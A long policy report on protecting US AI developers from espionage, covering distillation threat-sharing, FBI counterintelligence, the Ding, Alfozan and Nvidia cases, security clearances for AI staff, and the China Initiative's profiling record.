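The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, is the main place where they share information about distillation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to detect distillation attempts. Bloomberg also reported that month, according to Just Security, that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting the exchange.

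Many other industries have an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, which collects warnings and passes them to its members. For example, WaterISAC, the water utilities' center, posted the distillation advisory two days after its release, as its *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) shows. The 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a center for AI, but it was still under discussion in February 2026, with no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

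IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centers instead. IT-ISAC is the information technology industry's own center, so it has an obvious interest in that answer, but it has a point about ordinary hacking, because AI companies face many of the same attackers as other technology firms. Attempts to copy a model through its answers are more specialized, and the Forum's members already know the most about them.

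### Does sharing help, and does it run both ways?

Evidence from other sectors is mostly testimony. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that experts wanted the 2015 Act renewed for the long term, according to Bureaucracy Times. The 35 industry groups want the same. This suggests that companies value the legal protection, but not how many break-ins the sharing prevented, which is hard to measure because there is no incident to count when a warning succeeds.

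Health companies' experience suggests that legal protection affects how openly people talk. In mid-2026 the Department of Homeland Security replaced an earlier council for government and infrastructure companies with a new one called ANCHOR-CI. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter drops the old liability protections. Health-ISAC's security chief said that industry leaders had relied on those protections to discuss their weaknesses candidly.

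A common complaint is that companies give the government information and get little back. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in February that the administration had yet to address its own part in the collaboration. A House bill on distillation is similarly one-sided: it would create a confidential channel for developers to report attacks to the government, but Just Security can only presume that information would also flow back to them. The April memo promises to share tactics and names with companies, and the September advisory partly fulfilled that promise. But a public document can't include the information agencies most need to protect, such as which engineer a foreign service is trying to recruit or which supplier it has already broken into.

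## How does the state help against spies and recruiters?

The FBI is responsible for catching foreign spies inside the United States. It can read a suspect's messages under a warrant, search a home and make an arrest. But it often depends on the company to notice something first. Google and OpenAI each caught one of their own employees and then called the FBI. Intelligence agencies reportedly knew for months about a suspected spy close to the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, but the company appears not to have known.

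### How a foreign service recruits an insider

A foreign intelligence service starts by identifying people with access to what it wants. Networking sites, conference programs and the author lists of research papers show who works on what. The service then looks for a reason one of them might help, such as debt, a grudge against the employer or loyalty to another country.

The recruiter then approaches the target, usually without asking for secrets. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence as companies* (Ma, 2026) cites Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, who says the approach may start at a conference, through a business introduction or on a dating app. The subtle warning signs can include a relationship that moves unusually fast, or a new friend who keeps asking about sensitive business and wants to meet influential colleagues.

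Then the service offers a favor or applies pressure. In 2017 Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to lecture at a university in Nanjing and paid him $3,500. A small payment like that makes the next request harder to refuse. Later payments can be more secretive. In 2025 the Justice Department accused two people of helping China's Ministry of State Security pay for information with a "dead drop", cash left in a hidden place. As for pressure, Mahmood (2026) points out in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. This puts some employees at risk of coercion, but it is not evidence that any of them is a spy.

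The last step is tasking, when the service asks for something specific. Xu asked the engineer for design information and then for a list of the files on his work laptop. By that time the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to Europe to meet the engineer, and a US jury convicted him in 2021.

An intelligence service can also get its own person hired. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic warns in its stock market filing of applicants using false identities and of state-backed actors pressuring staff after they join.

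### What the FBI can do along the way

Government agents can brief a company's staff on the warning signs before a spy or recruiter approaches them. A briefing needs no classified information and costs little, but it only helps if employees then report odd contacts.

When an agency learns that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a particular person, the FBI can warn that person privately, in what officials call a defensive briefing. This protects someone who hasn't realized what is going on. But if the person has already agreed to help the foreign service, the warning reveals that the FBI is watching. Agents have to judge which case is more likely, and they have a lot of discretion. The intelligence agencies' formal duty to warn covers threats of killing, serious injury and kidnapping, but not attempts at recruitment.

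The FBI can also investigate without telling the suspect. Agents may want the suspect to stay at work so they can find out who is giving the orders, while the company wants the suspect out of the building. Confronting a suspect too early can let them escape. Twitter confronted its employee Ali Alzabarah in 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. In 2019, prosecutors charged him and Ahmad Abouammo, another former employee, over private user information that went to Saudi Arabia, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. Abouammo stood trial, and the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* shows that he was found guilty of acting as a foreign agent but not guilty on five counts of wire fraud.

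An arrest ends a suspect's access, but prosecutors need evidence they can use in open court, and an intercepted message may be too sensitive to disclose there.

Companies also get help from outside the FBI. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies. Some executives say this help is often one-sided, the same complaint companies make about sharing cyber intelligence.

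### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. According to the indictment, he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. He pasted their contents into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, he got involved with one Chinese startup and founded another.

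Google noticed first, but only in December 2023, when it detected further uploads about 19 months after the copying began. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google locked him out at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. The FBI searched his home in early January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, and arrested him that March.

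Nothing public suggests that any agency knew about Ding before Google did, or warned the company. Yet he had pitched his startup at an investor conference, so an intelligence analyst or a Google employee who followed Chinese startups might have spotted it.

Ding stole thousands of pages about Google's chips, its data centers and the software that runs them. These pages aren't enough to run a model, but they could help a rival build the computers to train one. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Mahmood writes that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers. The verdict doesn't establish this, because economic espionage only requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Ding may have gone through none of the recruitment steps above, in which case the FBI had no approach to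 detect.

### The listening device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says the company determined that the recorder had been installed about two days earlier. Security footage from earlier dates showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined in July 2025, near the room, where he was not authorized to attend meetings. OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on October 9.

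Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) notes that the offense carries up to five years in prison and that prosecutors had not yet said what the recordings were for. The charge does not allege that he was working for a foreign government.

In a later court filing, prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Prosecutors also allege that after the arrest, a Saudi military official booked and paid for a flight out of the country for Alfozan's family. Foreign job offers are legal, and good AI engineers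 get many offers, but the flight is harder to explain as ordinary recruitment.

Here too, the company noticed first. There is no public sign that any agency knew about the messages beforehand or had warned OpenAI. The FBI helped by acting quickly. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after the arrest.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It is harder to tell what the recorder picked up, because its contents were encrypted. Leavy adds that a bag in another room held Alfozan's ID and a second recording device. Executives used the conference room to discuss unreleased research and brief government officials, so the government may have lost information too.

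### The Nvidia affair

The best public example of the state noticing a suspected spy before the company did involves Nvidia, though Nvidia mainly makes the chips that AI developers train their models on. *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the *New York Times*, describes US surveillance of Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore data center company Megaspeed. Officials suspected her of steering Nvidia chips to China. They found that she had grown close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), and concluded that she was passing information to Beijing.

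China denies this. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) adds that Singapore's authorities had questioned her in 2025 while investigating Megaspeed and found too little evidence of a crime.

President Trump heard about the suspicion roughly a year before the scandal broke in the autumn of 2026, according to Figliuzzi, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, in *The Nvidia Honeypot* (2026). *The Spy, the Chipmaker, and the President* (Sellers, 2026) describes a warning that Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, gave on Air Force One on May 13, 2026, shortly before Jensen Huang boarded to join the president's trip to Beijing. A classified memo raising concerns also reached the Commerce Secretary, according to Free Press Journal's *Classified US Memo Raises National Security Concerns Over Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's* (2026).

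Nvidia seems to have received no warning from the government. ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted in Chinese* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who called Jensen Huang's meetings with the alleged spy a normal part of the job and said that if the government thought someone was a threat, "it would let us know". AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate on December 3 that he had no evidence she was a spy. But AP also mentions contradictory testimony from Nvidia's top lawyer, so it is unclear what the company knew.

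Officials may have had good reasons to keep quiet. A warning could have exposed the surveillance and ended their best chance of learning how chips were reaching China. They also had a political reason, because Trump was reportedly wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales and trade relations with Beijing. Asked in November whether he wished he had acted sooner, he said, "I don't think so." An unexplained private warning to be careful around Megaspeed's staff would have revealed fairly little and might have been enough.

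No one has publicly established what was lost. When Nvidia announced its investigation on November 8, it said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security. At the December hearing, however, a senator asked about a phone and a laptop that Alice Huang had been able to access. Jensen Huang said he had returned his old devices to the company and would cooperate with a forensic examination.

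Nvidia also lost its chief executive for a few weeks because of the affair. He resigned on November 12, after reports of a second affair, with an Nvidia executive, and had returned by the time he testified. While he was out, Vice President Vance offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The administration was evidently able to talk to the board about its chief executive when it wanted to.

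### Can companies hire their own spy catchers?

AI companies are hiring their own staff to do some of this work. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026 (up to mid-November), compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs that Ma reports. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. The figures don't show how many of these people came from government, because Revelio counts roles rather than previous employers.

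Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

These hires can replace part of what the state offers. A former FBI agent can train engineers to recognize an approach, interview an employee about a strange contact and judge when a case is worth reporting. But former officers lose their legal powers and their access to new intelligence. They also work for the people they may need to question. O'Neill says that by the time a security professional raises concerns, an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen, and a warning from the FBI might carry more weight.

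The three companies' 71 hires in 2026 are few compared with the FBI's tens of thousands of employees, but this hiring could still drain the agencies because officers who understand both espionage and AI are probably scarce. A former Secret Service agent quoted by Ma says that demand exceeds the supply of experienced people. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops just under $200,000. The figures don't show how many people left government to take these jobs, so the size of the loss is unknown. Better referrals may offset some of it, since former agents know what the FBI needs to open a case.

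### What help with vetting could consist of

Memorandum 11 lets agencies help willing developers vet their staff, most of whom have no security clearance. The simplest help is advice, such as how to spot a forged work history. An agency can give such advice without looking anyone up.

Criminal record checks are the next step. Private employers can generally check fingerprints against the FBI's files only where a statute allows it, as one does for nuclear power plants, so AI developers would need a similar law. The checks might not help much, because a well-chosen recruit is unlikely to have a criminal record.

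A search of intelligence files would be more useful but is legally harder. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops an agency from disclosing its records about a citizen or permanent resident without that person's written consent, although it has exceptions. A cautious program would therefore get the employee's written consent first, though consent means less when someone could lose their job for refusing. Most employees on work visas aren't covered by the Act, so they would have less protection.

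The US government has a precedent for checking workers who have no security clearance. Under a program that lapsed in 2023, high-risk chemical sites could send the Department of Homeland Security the names of people with access to sensitive areas, and the department compared them with the terrorist watchlist. When it found a match, the department dealt with law enforcement and did not routinely tell the site. At an AI developer, the same arrangement could leave a suspect with access to model weights while the FBI investigated.

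The FBI faces firm limits on what it can tell an employer. Agents generally can't show classified reports to uncleared staff, and they can't pass on what a grand jury has heard unless an exception applies. Court-approved rules also restrict how they share information about Americans from national security wiretaps. An agent may still be able to give a tip without the evidence behind it, such as a suggestion to look at one employee's downloads. The company can then search its own logs and act on what it finds. If it finds nothing, it has to decide whether to keep trusting the employee despite a tip that it can't check and the employee can't answer.

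## Could AI staff and offices be given security clearances?

A personnel clearance is a government finding that someone may see classified information. If a developer's security chief had one, an FBI agent with a tip about an employee could show the chief the classified report behind it. A facility clearance is the equivalent for a company and its premises. AI developers already have some cleared staff, mostly for work on classified government systems. Clearing everyone who can reach a developer's model weights would be a much bigger step, and the present rules do not provide for it because they protect government secrets, which do not include a company's weights.

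### How a person gets a clearance

A private-sector engineer can get a security clearance only if their employer requests it and the engineer needs classified information for a contract or similar agreement with the government. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations, sets these rules. It also forbids companies to clear extra people in advance and build up "a cache of cleared employees".

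The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, which asks about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators compare the answers with government and credit records, and they may interview the applicant and people who know them. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* explains that intelligence agencies look for honesty, discretion and loyalty to the United States, and for anything that might expose the applicant to blackmail. Some agencies also require a polygraph. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the file and decides whether to grant the clearance.

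To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on satellite images therefore has no right to read a Top Secret report about spies in Silicon Valley.

In the early 2020s, the government largely switched from reinvestigating clearance holders every few years to continuous vetting, in which automated record checks flag problems such as an arrest. About 984,000 enrollments come from industry, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Someone still has to look into each serious alert, and the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* shows the number of these cases open rising from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

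### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs published the latest averages for industry applicants, which officials presented for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June).

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Older figures are hard to compare with these. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret two quarters earlier, but that number covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so it is unclear whether the wait has grown. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also found that much of the data agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the actual time. The queue has grown, from 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 to more than 152,000 a few months later.

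Officials can grant temporary access while a case is pending if nothing bad has turned up. This access normally lasts up to a year, and only US citizens are eligible.

### What the company needs

A company can't apply for its own facility clearance either. Under the manual's section on *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a federal agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The sponsor can do this as early as the bidding stage if the company needs classified information to take part.

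The company must be organized under US law and located in the United States. Its senior manager, its security officer and the person in charge of its insider threat program must all hold clearances. Government officials can require other directors and executives to get clearances too, or let the company formally exclude them from classified information. Officials assess a parent and its subsidiary separately, so a developer could put classified work in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers. They may still decide that the parent needs a clearance as well.

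A company with a facility clearance still needs officials to approve its safeguards before it can keep classified documents in its offices. These safeguards include locked containers, or a "closed area" for material too large or awkward to lock away. The most sensitive intelligence belongs in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room built to keep out visitors and eavesdropping equipment. Companies get approval for SCIFs through particular contracts, so a developer can't build one on its own initiative and then request intelligence to store there.

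These rooms are expensive. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, the program's committee of government and industry representatives, an official described an arrangement in which small defense contractors and universities use a service provider's cleared systems instead of building their own. A developer that only wanted to read threat reports might not need its own room if its staff could use an agency's.

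### Foreign investors

Before granting a facility clearance, officials check whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) that could expose secrets or disrupt classified work. The company declares its foreign shareholders, loans, income and contracts. If foreign ownership is a problem, the remedy depends mainly on how much control it gives the owner.

| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | How it works |
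|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder and certifies every year that it has no access to classified information |
| A board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Control of the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board. Access to Top Secret and some other material generally needs an extra government finding |
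| Control of the company | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares and run the company independently. The owner keeps the financial benefit and can have a say in major steps such as a merger |

The last remedy costs the owner the most power, but it places no limit on the classified work the company can do.

Several AI developers have raised money abroad. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, for example, joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025. A small foreign stake without a board seat might require only a board resolution to address. Dependence on foreign revenue or loans could be harder to fix, because the remedies include ending contracts and cutting foreign income. A developer that relied on a foreign government for its data centers might be reluctant to make such changes to gain access to classified information.

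### Why the weights stay outside

All of these rules protect classified information, which means information that officials have decided needs protection under the executive order on classification or the Atomic Energy Act. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company that trains a model with its own money and data owns weights that are not classified. (They aren't controlled unclassified information either, since that category excludes what a company holds in its own systems and did not create or receive for the government.)

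So a developer could have a facility clearance, a SCIF and a cleared chief executive, and still let an uncleared engineer copy the weights to a laptop without breaking the manual's rules. Installing a copy of the model on a classified network would protect only that copy.

Clearing a company has some side benefits. The company must run an insider threat program and report adverse information about its cleared employees, some of whom may also guard the weights. But the clearance system would cover the weights themselves only through a contract, a change in the law, or a decision to classify them.

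### Fifty clearances, then a thousand

Suppose a developer wants Top Secret clearances for 50 executives and security staff so that the NSA can brief them on foreign hackers. An agency first has to sponsor the company and agree that all 50 need the information. If the company submits every case at once, it can expect an average wait of about eight months. The process may be much quicker for people who arrive from a government job with a current clearance. The Department of War takes about two days to accept the clearance of someone it has already vetted who moves within the department, although accepting it for a move to a private company may take longer.

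The 50 cleared staff could then learn which supplier a foreign service has broken into. They couldn't tell uncleared engineers this, but they could order them to cut off the supplier's access without explaining why. Clearing a few well-placed people is probably enough for this purpose.

If the company wanted to clear every researcher who can access its model weights (say, 1,000 people), current rules would prevent it from submitting most of them, because they need access to the company's secrets rather than classified government information. Congress or an agency would have to create a new basis for clearing them.

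Citizenship would be the next obstacle. The think tank MacroPolo found that of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022, only 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. A first degree is a rough guide to nationality, and many researchers with foreign degrees have since become US citizens. If the developer's staff had the same mix, 630 researchers would have foreign first degrees. If half of them were now citizens, the other 315 would still be ineligible for an ordinary clearance.

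The manual has an exception for noncitizens, called a limited access authorization, for rare cases in which a contract urgently needs someone's unusual skills and no suitable American is readily available. It excludes Top Secret material and all intelligence information, so it would be useless for threat briefings.

The other 685 cases would add less than half a percent to the queue of pending investigations, so the government could probably handle them. The delay would affect the developer more. It can start the process before a new hire's first day, but only once the candidate has accepted a written offer, and few sought-after researchers would want to spend eight months away from the main models. Some of the 315 would presumably move to a rival or leave the country.

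Barring noncitizens from accessing model weights would have some security value. Linwei Ding, who stole Google's files, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of planting the recorder at OpenAI, are both foreign citizens. But neither case depended on access to weights, and the rule would exclude hundreds of people whom nobody suspects, which raises questions about fairness and hiring. Separating people by citizenship can also be hard. When a government directive barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models in June 2026, the company took both offline (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

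### What developers have done and asked for

Developers have mostly had staff cleared to serve government customers. Anthropic released a line of models for classified work in June 2025. When OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026, it said cleared engineers would help run them and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. Constantin describes former intelligence officers at both companies, who may be easier to clear than most, but a long enough break in employment requires a new clearance decision.

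In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to speed up clearances for industry staff. The White House's Memorandum 11 calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help with national security, though it does not create a clearance program for AI developers. Reserve members who handled secrets would need clearances, so joining could give some of a developer's researchers a reason to hold one.

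Automation may shorten the wait for clearances. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official at the defense counterintelligence agency describes using AI for many tiny decisions that then go to a human. The time saved will depend on which decisions AI handles. Adjudication takes more than half the time in the average Top Secret case, so faster record searches alone would leave most of the delay.

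The Secretary of Homeland Security can already clear people in critical infrastructure companies to receive classified cyber threat information, and the department does much of the work that a company security officer would otherwise do. This option would suit the 50 executives and security staff better than a defense contract would, but it would do little for the 1,000 researchers.

A status for researchers that is lighter than a clearance could follow the model of the government's "public trust" positions. People in these jobs could do harm by abusing their position, but they don't handle national security secrets. The government vets them and is moving them to continuous vetting. A version for AI staff could cover people with access to model weights and admit noncitizens, because it would not give them classified information. The program would need legal authority for the checks and an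 appeal process for anyone who failed them.

### Clearances as a license to do research

In December 2026 the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' results and use them to break codes.

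A contractor's employee normally needs a clearance to see the government's secrets, but these researchers would need one to continue work that their own companies had started. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or how anyone would enforce them, and it notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Under the usual citizenship rules, noncitizens would have to stop working on the subject. That may be tolerable for a narrow field with obvious intelligence value, but it would be far more disruptive for AI research as a whole.

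### Spies who had clearances

Some of the most damaging insiders had clearances, which is the obvious objection to relying on them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two polygraph tests during that time. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor when he copied a huge number of NSA files in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a cleared technician in the Air National Guard, posted intelligence reports in an online chat group until his arrest in 2023.

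Nobody can say how well clearances work. Defenders of the system can fairly point out that only its failures become famous, and no one knows how many spies the investigations turned away or how many never applied because they expected to fail. The Performance Accountability Council reports that continuous vetting turns up information that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported, but it counts alerts, which can be for an unpaid debt rather than spying.

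The cases also differ in what went wrong. Ames had worked at the CIA for more than 20 years before he began spying in 1985, so no investigation at the start of his career could have caught him. Regular financial checks might have, since he bought a $540,000 house in cash while on a government salary. Snowden and Teixeira could reach far more material than their jobs required, and Teixeira's supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he had no reason to see. Better vetting might have missed both men, but stricter enforcement of need to know would have limited what they could take. A developer can limit access to its model weights in the same way without getting security clearances for its staff.

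## When does counterintelligence become profiling?

Vetting can harm innocent people as well as miss spies. Counterintelligence becomes profiling when officials or employers suspect people because of their ancestry or nationality rather than their actions. Critics accused the US Justice Department of profiling under the China Initiative, its 2018–2022 program to stop Chinese economic espionage. These accusations matter to AI developers because many of the best AI researchers come from China.

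### From spies to grant forms

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue hackers and thieves of trade secrets. Some of the cases the Justice Department counted under the Initiative fit that aim, such as the prosecution of Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer who tried to recruit an engineer at GE Aviation. But prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for federal grants. A hidden job can be a warning sign, but lying on a grant application is a different offense from stealing technology.

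The department never defined what counted as an Initiative case, so the best tally comes from *MIT Technology Review*, which counted 77 cases in December 2021. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned "research integrity", mostly disclosure issues. Of the 148 people charged, nearly 90 percent were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction figure is low partly because 95 people still faced charges, 71 of whom were abroad or missing.

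Prosecutors did worse in the cases against academics. They indicted nearly two dozen, and Law360's *'Overheated'* found more dismissals than convictions. It also describes cases that prosecutors abruptly dropped in July 2021. Documents in those cases showed that some people inside the FBI had doubted the prosecutions. Prosecutors dropped many of the cases against scientists before trial, so Physics World seems to be wrong that most ended in acquittals or hung juries.

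The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022, citing a perception that it portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal, and replaced it with a broader strategy against threats from foreign states. Two years later, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with stealing Google's files, which shows that they could still pursue this kind of theft without the Initiative.

### Gang Chen and Anming Hu

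Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, on January 14, 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese ties from the Department of Energy, which funded his work, and pointed to about $19 million from a Chinese university. MIT said the money was for a collaboration between the two universities. A year later prosecutors dropped every charge after energy officials told them that Chen had not been required to disclose the ties. By then his lab had closed and his research group had disbanded. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that he later moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics.

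Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, taught engineering at the University of Tennessee. An FBI agent suspected him of spying, and agents watched him and his son for nearly two years without finding evidence of it. Prosecutors then charged Hu with hiding a part-time job at a Beijing university from NASA, which by law can't fund work with Chinese institutions. At the trial in 2021, the agent admitted that he had falsely told the University of Tennessee that Hu worked for the Chinese military and had used false information to put him on a no-fly list. The jury deadlocked, and a judge acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he meant to cheat NASA. The University of Tennessee had fired him but later gave him his job back.

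Some academics did lie. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of making false statements and of tax offenses over his work for a Chinese university.

Statistics suggest that prosecutors are biased against people of Chinese heritage, but they don't settle the question. *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report* (Guo, 2021) describes a study by the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. According to the study, prosecutors were more likely to bring economic espionage charges against people of Chinese heritage than against anyone else, but less likely to convict them. The lower conviction rate is the stronger evidence of bias, because one would expect it if prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against people of Chinese heritage. But *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a law review article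 that found similar gaps, could not rule out that Chinese Americans had begun to commit more espionage.

### What the scrutiny did to science

The best-known survey is by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2023. Between December 2021 and March 2022 they received answers from 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities:

- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
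- 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.
- 45 percent of those who had won federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.
- 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and people who were already worried were probably more likely to answer. They acknowledge that such biases would exaggerate the harm. Respondents also had other reasons for unease, since 83 percent had been insulted outside work in the past year. The survey is good evidence that fear was widespread, but many respondents who thought about leaving may never do so.

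The same team traced actual moves through the affiliations that scientists list on their papers. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with departures up 75 percent after the Initiative began. This before-and-after comparison can't show how many left because of the Initiative, since returns to China had already grown to between three and five times their late-2000s level by 2018, and the pandemic disrupted the years that followed. Leaving is also common among scientists of all origins, with a quarter of those trained in the US eventually doing so (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*).

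Stronger evidence comes from studies that compare scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues to similar scientists who had worked with other foreign colleagues. If both groups faced the same pandemic and job market, any gap that opened between them after 2018 probably has something to do with China. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for about 113,000 life scientists in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. They focused on a parallel campaign in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, investigated hundreds of grant holders over foreign ties. Scientists with past Chinese coauthors later published about 2 percent fewer papers in the field's main database, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 percent. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

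Li and colleagues extended the comparison to other sciences and to funding. They matched 6,926 scientists who had Chinese coauthors with 13,685 who did not. Those with Chinese coauthors ended up with 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the comparison group. Many switched topics, which recovered some of the lost funding, but switching didn't protect scientists of Asian descent or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. They counted anyone who published nothing for three years as having stopped, which could include an engineer who took a job at a secretive company.

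Together, these comparisons make it likely that political pressure over China harmed American research. They can't separate the Initiative's effect from that of the NIH's investigations, visa limits or the wider dispute with Beijing. They also don't measure how many thefts the scrutiny prevented.

### How much AI depends on researchers from China

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) looked at researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2019. Among those working at US institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. By 2022, the share with first degrees from China had risen to 38 percent, according to MacroPolo's data. The mix inside any one developer could be quite different from the mix among conference authors, but *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Institute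 for Progress, 2025) also reports that most AI talent with doctorates in the United States is foreign-born.

Sheehan and Zhuang found that of 100 top Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025 and only ten worked for Chinese ones. But even one departure can matter a lot. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, founded Moonshot AI, which US agencies now accuse of distilling American models. An analyst quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) worries most about losing tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. If a country drives researchers to a rival, the rival gains that knowledge without having to steal it.

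### The return of suspicion

On October 15, 2026, the conservative site Hot Air published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026), six days after the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer over a recorder at OpenAI. Nobody can answer the title's question because, as the Cato Institute notes, there is almost no data on how common espionage is. Cato adds that both sides of the immigration debate argue from anecdotes.

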